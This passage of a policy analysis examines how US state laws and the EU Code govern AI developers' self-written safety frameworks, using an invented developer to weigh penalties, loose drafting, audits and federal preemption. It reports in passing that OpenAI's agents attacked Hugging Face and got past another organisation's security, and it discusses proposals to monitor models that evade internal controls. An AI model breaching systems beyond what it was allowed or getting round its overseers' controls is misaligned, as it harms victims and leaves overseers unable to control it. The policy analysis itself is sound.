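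Larkfield lowered the requirement for L6 from 95 per cent to 90 because, it said, some of the requests in its test set that the filter failed to block were harmless. Suppose the set contains 1,000 requests labelled dangerous, and the filter blocked 910. If 50 were harmless and the filter let them all through, the true score is 910 out of 950, or 95.8 per cent, and L6 passes under the old requirement. Larkfield should then have corrected the set and kept the requirement at 95. If only ten were harmless and the filter let them all through, the score is 91.9 per cent and L6 fails. The mistake in the test doesn't justify lowering the requirement to 90 in either case.

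The same comparison works for real revisions if the old version is applied to the new model. If the model passes both versions, the release did not depend on the change, as seems to be true of OpenAI's clause on rivals. If it passes only the new one, it matters when the company began drafting and who sought the change. A proposal the safety team made before the model's test results is good evidence of a correction, while one a product manager requested after seeing them is good evidence of an escape from the old requirements. It also matters whether the company replaced what it removed. Anthropic did not do so with its footnote of May 2025, since no other part of the theft standard covered the engineers the footnote excluded.

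The February 2026 rewrite fits neither description. Anthropic argued that it could not accept being the only company bound by its old safeguards. It did not claim that they were a mistaken response to the danger, and it still recommends comparable ones to the industry. Records of drafts and test results have little bearing on Anthropic's argument. It would be better tested by evidence of whether a competitor was close enough to take the lead during a pause and whether that competitor's safeguards were weaker.

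Companies hold most of the useful evidence and may not keep it. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep drafts or the test results they had when they decided to change a framework.

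## How penalties and freedom of drafting affect what developers write

A developer that must follow its own safety framework has a reason to do what it promised. It may also have a reason to promise less. The argument that the adherence duty encourages loose frameworks has four premises:

1. If a developer breaks a precise promise, the authorities can prove it and seek a penalty.
2. If a developer makes a vague promise, the authorities will struggle to prove that it broke it.
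3. The content duty is so undemanding that a vague framework can satisfy it.
4. A developer can cheaply replace a precise promise with a vague one.

If all four are true, a developer that wants to limit its liability should write as loosely as it can.

Most of this holds in California. The adherence duty in SB 53 has no exception for small breaches, so every figure a developer puts in its framework is another commitment it could breach. The act requires frameworks to cover ten topics but doesn't clearly require specifics. It encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports but doesn't require it, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. To weaken a promise, a developer must issue a new version of its framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

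Vagueness may not protect a developer, because a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can't be sure what a court will consider appropriate. It would be safer with a precise promise that is easy to keep. If Larkfield, the invented developer, promised a filter that blocks at least 60 per cent of dangerous requests, it could beat that figure every time and have the records to prove it. A framework can therefore be loose because it is vague or because its standards are low, and a rule against vagueness may just lead developers to set lower standards.

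### One promise, four drafts

Suppose Larkfield is deciding how its framework will describe its biology testing. It later tests L5 with a multiple-choice quiz instead of the graduate trial, then releases the model with a filter that blocks 88 per cent of dangerous requests. Whether Larkfield has broken its framework depends on which draft it chose.

| Draft | What would breach it | Did Larkfield breach it? |
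|---|---|---|
| "We will run the graduate trial before every release, and will not release a model above our threshold unless its filter blocks 95 per cent of the test set." | Any release without the trial, or the release of a model above the threshold with a weaker filter | Yes, by skipping the trial. The filter may be a second breach, but that depends on a score Larkfield never obtained. |
| "We will test every model for biological risk before release and apply appropriate safeguards." | Releasing a model with no real test, or with safeguards that are plainly inadequate | Probably not, although a court might decide that a quiz is too weak to count as a test |
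| "We aim to test major models for biological risk and to apply safeguards where practicable." | Never having had that aim, for instance because nobody planned or paid for any tests | Almost certainly not |
| "We may consider biological testing when we decide whether to release a model." | Practically nothing | No |

The drafts also differ in the evidence the Attorney General would need to prove a violation. Under the strictest draft, a release date and missing test results would be enough. To show that safeguards were not "appropriate", the state would need expert witnesses, and Larkfield would bring its own. To show that Larkfield never "aimed" to run tests, the state would need internal messages or a witness.

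A document with the loosest wording, full of "may consider," might not count as a framework at all, and Larkfield would then face a penalty even though it had broken no promise. New York's requirement to describe testing "in detail" would probably rule out every draft except the strictest. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, so none of the other three drafts would be enough by itself.

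A cautious lawyer in California might therefore choose the second draft. It contains the word "will", covers the topic and sounds like a commitment, but Larkfield could replace an 80-person trial with a quiz and probably still comply.

### What a breach earns and what it costs

A company that cares only about money will break a promise if the gain, *G*, is greater than the expected penalty, *p* × *F*. Here *p* is the chance that an authority detects the breach and wins a penalty, and *F* is the size of that penalty.

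Recruiting graduates for the L5 trial would have taken Larkfield six weeks. Suppose L5 earns $2 million a week in profit and customers who have to wait will go to a rival. Larkfield then gains $12 million by skipping the trial. The maximum combined penalty in California for its two clearest violations, skipping the trial and reporting that it had followed its framework, is $2 million. If the chance of a penalty is 20 per cent, the expected cost is at most $400,000. The breach would be profitable even if the maximum penalty were certain. At a 20 per cent chance, the penalties would have to total $60 million to cancel out the gain.

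New York could add as much as $4 million for the same two violations, if a court treats the second as a subsequent one. Illinois could add another $4 million once its framework duties begin in 2028. If all three states won the maximum, Larkfield would pay $10 million and still be $2 million ahead.

The result depends on the size of the gain. If most customers would have waited for L5, Larkfield might lose only $1 million by running the trial. California's $2 million penalty would then be enough to deter the company if the chance of incurring it were above 50 per cent.

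The maximum state penalties are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and it takes in $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation, in about half an hour.

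For a company with turnover above €500 million, an EU fine can reach 3 per cent of the preceding year's worldwide turnover, or about eleven days' revenue. If the company is growing fast, the fine equals fewer days of its current revenue. Larkfield, with a turnover of €800 million, could be fined up to €24 million. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, the expected fine would exceed the $12 million gain if the chance of the full fine was above 50 per cent. But the Commission would first have to show that Larkfield had infringed the AI Act, not just its own framework.

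Nobody yet knows *p*, because no authority appears to have won a penalty under any of these laws. There is reason to think it is low, since outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply with their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

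Small penalties give developers little reason to keep their promises, but also less reason to draft loosely to avoid penalties. On the figures above, replacing the strictest draft with the second one would save Larkfield an expected $400,000. That would pay for some lawyers' time, but it is small compared with the $12 million the company could make by skipping the trial under either draft.

If California raised its maximum to $60 million per violation, the expected penalty for two violations would be $24 million, and Larkfield would no longer gain by breaking a strict promise. It could still make its $12 million by adopting the second draft before it released L5. Raising penalties sharply without changing the content duty would therefore give developers a much stronger reason to loosen their frameworks than they have today.

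### Pressures in the other direction

What a developer writes has consequences besides fines. Some encourage it to write a firmer framework. Several depend on somebody catching the developer breaking a promise, and those make vague promises even more attractive.

Reputation gives developers a reason to write strong frameworks, but also a reason to avoid specific commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company that publishes a weak framework may look bad beside its rivals. But a specific accusation is easier to report than a general weakness. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February because the disputed item in OpenAI's framework began with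 "require". It would have had much less to accuse OpenAI of if the item had begun with "consider".

A breach is more likely to come to light if employees can report it safely. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must let the staff who handle serious safety risks report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on its investigation. The law also protects these employees if they go to the Attorney General. These rules raise *p*, which gives a developer more reason to keep the promises it makes, but also more reason to avoid making promises in the first place.

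Whatever the framework says, the same employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thought L5 was dangerous could report it even if Larkfield had promised only to "consider" testing. The Attorney General might then find that Larkfield had not violated SB 53, but could investigate under other laws.

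Under those laws a court can issue an injunction, which might cost a developer far more than a fine if it delayed a release by months. Vague wording would help Larkfield against a deception claim but not against a public nuisance claim, where a judge might even see the vagueness as a sign of carelessness.

Customers could ask for firm promises too. A hospital that buys access to L5 might insist on a contract that specifies the trial and the 95 per cent filter. Some evidence for this kind of pressure comes from manufacturing, where large companies have required suppliers to adopt environmental management systems. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a survey of 3,200 plants by Richard Andrews and others. In these self-reported results, plants that had adopted a system because a customer demanded it improved more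 on energy use, recycling and spills than plants without one, but did not differ significantly on other measures. However, a hospital's contract protects the hospital's interests, which may have little to do with whether strangers can use L5 to plan an attack.

The EU Code may be the strongest pressure on developers to write precisely. A developer that writes a single framework for Europe and California has to include measurable tiers, a safety margin and a justification for the risks it accepts. California law would then bind it to all of these, and each broken commitment could cost $1 million.

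That is also a reason to write two documents. Larkfield could send a detailed one to the AI Office and publish a less detailed one for California. OpenAI already describes its published document as a summary of its EU framework. A developer may have other reasons to do this, such as keeping its security arrangements secret, but Californian officials can still enforce only the published version, which omits detail that European officials can read.

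### How loose the published frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100 per cent. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them all.

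Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have earned 54 per cent.

These grades partly measure loose drafting directly, because "we may consider" earned fewer points than "we will". Such wording is common where a promise would be burdensome. No company scored above 50 per cent on whether it would halt development if its safeguards failed. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. No company reached 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify.

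Developers may be vague for the innocent reason that nobody knows how to be more precise. That fits the low scores on analysing and evaluating risk, where even a combination of every developer's best work would have earned only 39 per cent. It fits governance less well, where the combined score was 75 per cent but the median was 20. Companies in banking and aviation have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Developers could copy these arrangements today, but most had not committed to them.

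Developers can also be precise about test schedules. Anthropic earned full marks for saying how often it would evaluate its models, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. A schedule is easy to write, but a developer can easily miss it, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late.

Another finding by Stelling and colleagues fits the liability argument. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five they considered the leaders in capability. They suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The other explanation they offer is that the leaders have something to learn from smaller developers.

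The grades are an imperfect measure of how loose the frameworks are. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge the quality of that process, so a clear but lenient threshold could score well. They had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced, and left out Anthropic's compliance framework because it was less comprehensive.

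The bigger difficulty is that the study appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 applied, so developers had written these loose frameworks when nobody could penalise them for breaking one. Some may have anticipated the law, but it can't be the main cause of loose wording that predates it. Scientific uncertainty, a desire for commercial flexibility and fear of embarrassment could all have produced the same wording.

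A test of the law's effect would compare frameworks from before and after it applied. The closest study to this, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them.

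When developers revised their frameworks, they tended to remove numbers from their thresholds. One Google DeepMind threshold applied to models that accelerated AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", though the company said it had sharpened its definitions.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, weakened commitments would make up just under half of all material changes. This would overstate the improvement, since a company can add several minor promises while dropping an important one, but developers did add commitments as well as weaken them.

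Weakening accounted for 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before 1 January 2026, and 72 per cent in those completed afterwards. If SB 53 had encouraged looser drafting, that share should have risen. Developers did not become more open about their changes. In their own accounts of revisions, they failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of material changes before that date and 67 per cent after it. Only three of the earlier revisions and five of the later ones came with an account, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion from them.

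Zhu and a language model did the coding, and only other language models checked it. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker but much less on whether the company had disclosed the change, so the finding about weakening is more reliable than the one about disclosure.

Another problem with using this comparison to judge SB 53 is that the evidence is thinnest on the documents that liability should affect most. For Anthropic, Zhu traced the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Anthropic also published four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law, between December 2025 and July 2026, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the old wording.

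### What happened when other industries wrote their own plans

Governments required companies to write their own safety plans long before SB 53. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this approach from two more familiar ones, in which a regulator tells firms which technology to use or what result to achieve. They argue that planning requirements make most sense when results are expensive to measure and firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technology suits them all.

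Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Nobody can readily measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and a safeguard that works this year may fail next year. One difference is that there are only a few large frontier developers, whereas the American rules on chemical accidents cover more than 25,000 sites.

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, which has a cost. If it plans, it identifies a set of measures and then decides whether to carry them out. The regulator can penalise a failure to plan, a failure to follow the plan, or both. Which penalties the regulator needs depends on how far the firm's interests coincide with the public's.

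If the measures save the firm money, making it look for them is enough. If they are expensive, a penalty is also needed to make the firm adopt them, but that penalty can discourage it from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to it on average, and it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm will no longer plan voluntarily.

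Requiring a plan solves only part of this problem. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the regulator can't judge how good a firm's planning is, the firm will probably write a plan that minimises its own costs. They also expect firms to hide inconvenient findings. This is a more general version of the loose-drafting argument, and it suggests a weakness in SB 53. The state can penalise Larkfield for having no framework or for breaking its own, but no official is responsible for deciding whether Larkfield looked hard enough for biological risks or chose a sensible threshold.

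Experience with food safety rules suggests that this problem arises in practice. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to identify the points in their processes where contamination could occur, set their own limit for each one and monitor it. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. Some of these firms may have lacked the expertise, so the omissions were not necessarily deliberate. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice and that would be expensive to fix.

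The department still found 10 to 60 per cent less Salmonella than before, depending on the product. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Meat regulators also had two advantages that AI regulators lack: inspectors in every plant and the ability to test the meat for bacteria regardless of the company's plan.

Massachusetts tried nearly the opposite design for toxic chemicals. A firm that uses large quantities must analyse how it could use less and have a state-authorised planner certify its plan. It doesn't have to follow or publish the plan, so it can write down an expensive idea without committing to it. In one survey, about 80 per cent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

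The best evidence on such laws comes from Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?* Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the others did not, which gave Bennear a comparison that the food studies lacked. In data over time from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, those under planning rules cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals.

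This supports content duties, because it shows that making firms plan can change what they do even when the state leaves the substance to them. It is much weaker evidence about an adherence duty, since at least one of these laws, in Massachusetts, had none. Factories may also save money by using fewer chemicals, while many AI safeguards offer no such saving. A filter costs money to run and annoys legitimate users when it refuses them by mistake, and six weeks of testing can lose customers. The other environmental programmes that Coglianese and Nash review had effects ranging from clearly positive to none. Several experts at the conference they summarise doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make large investments or change their business strategies.

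This research supports requiring AI developers to write a framework more strongly than it supports relying on what they write. Developers will probably find and adopt cheap improvements once they have to look for them. For expensive measures, someone outside the company has to be able to judge whether the plan is serious or merely convenient for the developer.

### Where each law leaves the most room

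California's law leaves the most room for vague frameworks, because no agency can demand more detail than a developer chooses to give. The Carnegie guide *Trust but Verify* identifies generating evidence about AI risks for later policy as one of the law's main purposes, and vague frameworks would give legislators little such evidence.

In New York, it is easier for a developer to write lenient commitments than vague ones. DIGIT may be able to insist on numbers but probably can't choose them, so Larkfield could comply by setting a threshold its models are unlikely to reach and a filter standard they are sure to meet. Because New York's penalties rise to $3 million for later violations, a developer has slightly more reason there than in California to set standards it can comfortably meet.

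Illinois adopted California's wording, so the same vague framework should be acceptable there. The state's annual audit makes a broken promise much more likely to be discovered, which is valuable if the promise is firm, but it also gives developers a new reason to weaken their promises before the audits begin in 2028. If a framework says only "we aim to test major models", the auditor may have to report that the company has substantially complied.

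The EU leaves less room for either kind of looseness. The Commission can act on a breach of the AI Act whatever the developer promised, so a developer has less to gain from writing a weak framework. Developers have the most freedom in judging whether a risk is acceptable, because the Code sets no maximum level of risk and each developer supplies its own criteria and reasons. The AI Office can challenge those reasons, but the public may never see them.

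## Outside checks proposed for self-written frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues propose in a November 2026 guide for the Carnegie Endowment that developers design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims about it. How much officials can check depends on how detailed the frameworks are. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California must make early, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incoming incident reports. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

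They value SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later policy, which is a good reason to ask for a lot of detail. Officials would learn almost nothing if Larkfield, the invented developer, promised only "appropriate expert methods". If it described its graduate trial, an outsider could ask for both groups' scores, repeat the trial and compare it with another company's.

Ziosi and colleagues want governments to verify claims about risk and about how well a developer's practices work, which goes beyond checking whether the developer kept its promises. Larkfield's filter for L4 blocked 97 per cent of the dangerous requests in the company's own test set. If an outside evaluator wrote 1,000 new requests and the filter blocked only 700, Larkfield would still have kept its promise, because its framework refers to the company's own test set, but the state would know that the safeguard is weak.

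The guide's summary calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

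OpenAI's main request was that developers be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. At present, a developer has to do this only if its own framework says so. The new duty would apply regardless of the framework, so it would be a small part of the compliance standard that developers did not write. But OpenAI did not propose how closely developers must monitor, so a company that reviewed one activity log in a thousand might argue that it was meeting the duty.

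OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. SB 53 already requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but that requirement mainly addresses theft. OpenAI's proposal addresses the model's own actions, so it could fill the gap in the monitoring duty for attacks on a developer's own systems.

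A third request was for prompt written notice to affected parties. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company had argued for this in California. Notice would be required when a model got past another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would help a victim that had not detected the intrusion, but not necessarily the state, because the notice would go to the victim and a failed attack would not require one. KQED wrote after the Hugging Face attack that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often developers had kept quiet about models going rogue, and OpenAI's proposal would only partly fill that gap.

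The three requests address the kind of accident OpenAI had just had. None of them would affect Larkfield's biology threshold or require it to run the trial it skipped for L5.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original, stronger bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from January 2026, though an auditor might not have finished the first one before the July attack. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

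OpenAI requested its amendments ten days before the 2026 deadline for passing bills, which left the legislature little time to update the law. As of early December, California does not appear to have enacted any of them. The bill that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator announced that month will have to go through the new session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Wiener predicted early in the year that the audit provisions could return under the next governor, who takes office in January 2027.

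California passed two bills that prepare for AI audits. The legislature approved SB 813 at the end of August, and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said the state had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026)). Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems from outside. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

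Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

### Four kinds of check

**Required minimum content** addresses vagueness. New York's demand for detail and the EU Code's measurable tiers already do some of this. A lawmaker could also set the content itself, for instance by requiring every filter to block 95 per cent of a public test set, but no American law does so. Without such a rule, Larkfield can still adopt its looser threshold of 88 as long as it describes it clearly. Even a well-drafted framework doesn't show whether the company later follows it.

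**An independent audit of adherence**, such as the annual one in Illinois, should uncover the missing L5 trial but would pass a framework with a threshold of 88. A clean report could make matters worse, because a hospital might take "independently audited" to mean "safe".

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books. The comparison only partly fits, because accountants test a company's figures against accounting rules that the company did not write, while an auditor of adherence tests Larkfield against its own rules. On a related point, Bogen told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations.

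Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed **an independent judgment of adequacy** in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in Congress in July 2026. According to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would license verification organisations to assess whether each very large developer's framework, "when followed properly", is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk.

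An assessor could tell Larkfield that 88 is too high because L4, at 62, already gives substantial help with a dangerous task. But even an adequate framework achieves nothing if Larkfield skips the trial, so this check also needs an audit of whether Larkfield follows its framework. The FRONTIER Act also provides for audits.

The other weakness is that the assessor's own standard may be loose. Suppose Larkfield can choose between two licensed assessors, one that would reject a threshold of 88 and one that would accept it. If Larkfield is paying, it will hire the lenient assessor unless the licensing agency compares the two decisions and is willing to withdraw a licence.

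**Regulator approval** takes the final decision away from the developer and from anyone the developer pays. Senate negotiators have discussed something close to it, a draft bill that would let federal officials block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A power to block is weaker than an approval requirement because the developer can still release its model if the regulator is busy and does nothing. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model has the same weakness.

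Approval costs more than the other checks because the developer has to wait. If L5 earns $2 million a week, a ten-week review costs Larkfield $20 million even if the regulator finds nothing wrong. The regulator also needs staff who can tell a good trial from a bad one, or it will rely on the developer's account.

| Check | If Larkfield skips the trial for L5 | If Larkfield sets its threshold at 88 |
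|---|---|---|
| Required minimum content | The breach is easier to prove, once somebody finds it | No effect, unless the law fixes the threshold |
| Audit of adherence | The auditor should find it | The auditor passes the framework |
| Judgment of adequacy | The assessor may not notice, because the framework itself is sound | The assessor can reject the framework |
| Regulator approval | The regulator can demand the results before release | The regulator can refuse the release |

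### Cost, scarce auditors and unsettled science

OpenAI has said that the security it added after the attack required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, argued that a legal duty to do such work would hurt smaller competitors most. Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that it could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had used the same argument about competition against state rules in 2025.

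The objection is weak for audits of frameworks under current laws, because a company needs a framework only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. An audit costing $2 million a year would cost such a company less than 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The objection would be stronger if a state extended the duties to companies with large research budgets and little revenue, as the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act 2.0 want to do.

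A shortage of auditors is harder to fix with money. Auditors who check adherence must understand the tests well enough to recognise a missing or meaningless one. Assessing adequacy requires knowing what the tests should be, and many people with that knowledge work for developers or may soon do so. The later careers of people who worked on the Carnegie guide show how small the field is: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. These moves are no reason to doubt the guide, but an audit industry that recruits from the same group will have trouble staying independent of the companies it audits. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report on that independence every year.

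States are trying to increase the supply of AI auditors. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for them, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. California's register may reduce the supply at first, since unregistered auditors can't work, but it should make worthless audits harder to sell.

The unsettled science is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they respond too early. King supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves technical standards out of the law, so assessors can change their expectations as methods improve.

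But even with that flexibility, an assessor wouldn't know which thresholds to accept today. Like the AI Office, it would have a stronger case against an extreme threshold than against a merely lenient one. It could reject clear failures and ask for reasons in the middle cases, without claiming to know the right number. This uncertainty isn't a reason to oppose an audit of adherence, because an auditor can check whether 80 graduates took part without resolving the scientific questions.

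### The federal challenge to state laws

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane supports independent audits but warns against "mission creep" in the states, arguing that they should not carry out highly technical reviews because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. This argument is strong for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, but weak for checking whether a company ran a test it had promised, because that check needs no security clearance.

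Companies also object to having to follow different rules in different states. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California environmental law that made housing much harder to build. It added that Chinese developers would benefit if inconsistent state rules slowed their American rivals. This objection is weak when applied to frameworks, because one document could satisfy California, New York and Illinois.

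SB 53 already has a narrow way to avoid duplication. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, and breaks the state law if it fails to. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes a matching provision in New York, where the developer must also send the state copies of its federal reports. Neither provision covers frameworks, so even if a federal agency approved Larkfield's framework, Larkfield would still have to meet every duty the framework creates under California law.

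In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Wiener called the order "outrageous". The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Cooley reports that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to displace the state laws.

Members of Congress have since offered several versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have displaced state laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act displaces less state law, but the advocacy group ARI still objected to that displacement in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws. Lehane urged Congress in September to act before it adjourned.

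As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals, so the state laws remain in force. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. New York's law begins to apply two days earlier, on 1 January.

### What would remain of the adherence duty

If Congress displaced the state laws on frontier AI without replacing them, Larkfield would no longer have to publish a framework in the United States or follow its existing one. But if it left the old framework on its website, with the sentence "We run the graduate trial before every release", and then skipped the trial, the Federal Trade Commission could still accuse it of deception. California's Attorney General could do the same under the Unfair Competition Law if Congress had left general consumer law intact.

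Larkfield could avoid both by deleting the sentence before it released the model. SB 53 makes that harder, because a developer must always have a framework that covers the ten topics and must publish its reasons for any material change. Under general law alone, the duty to follow the framework would become a duty not to advertise a practice the company had given up. If Larkfield had signed the EU Code, it would still owe the AI Office a framework, but no American official could enforce it.

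If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act instead, the largest developers would have to meet an adequacy test that no state now imposes. Federal officials would take over enforcement, and state attorneys general could lose their power to sue developers that break their frameworks. ARI objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, so the attorneys general might also lose a source of evidence. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left SB 53's protections narrow. Those protections still let a member of Larkfield's testing team report the missing trial to the Attorney General.

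Under a federal duty of care, as in the Senate draft, a court would ask whether Larkfield had been reasonably careful, and following a lax framework to the letter would be a poor defence. American courts have often let plaintiffs use a company's own safety rules as evidence of what counts as careful conduct, without treating every breach as negligence. Larkfield's strict promise to run the trial could therefore count against it in a case over L5, while a rival that had promised nothing would not face that evidence. Unless Congress also required detailed frameworks, the duty of care could give developers another reason to write loose ones.
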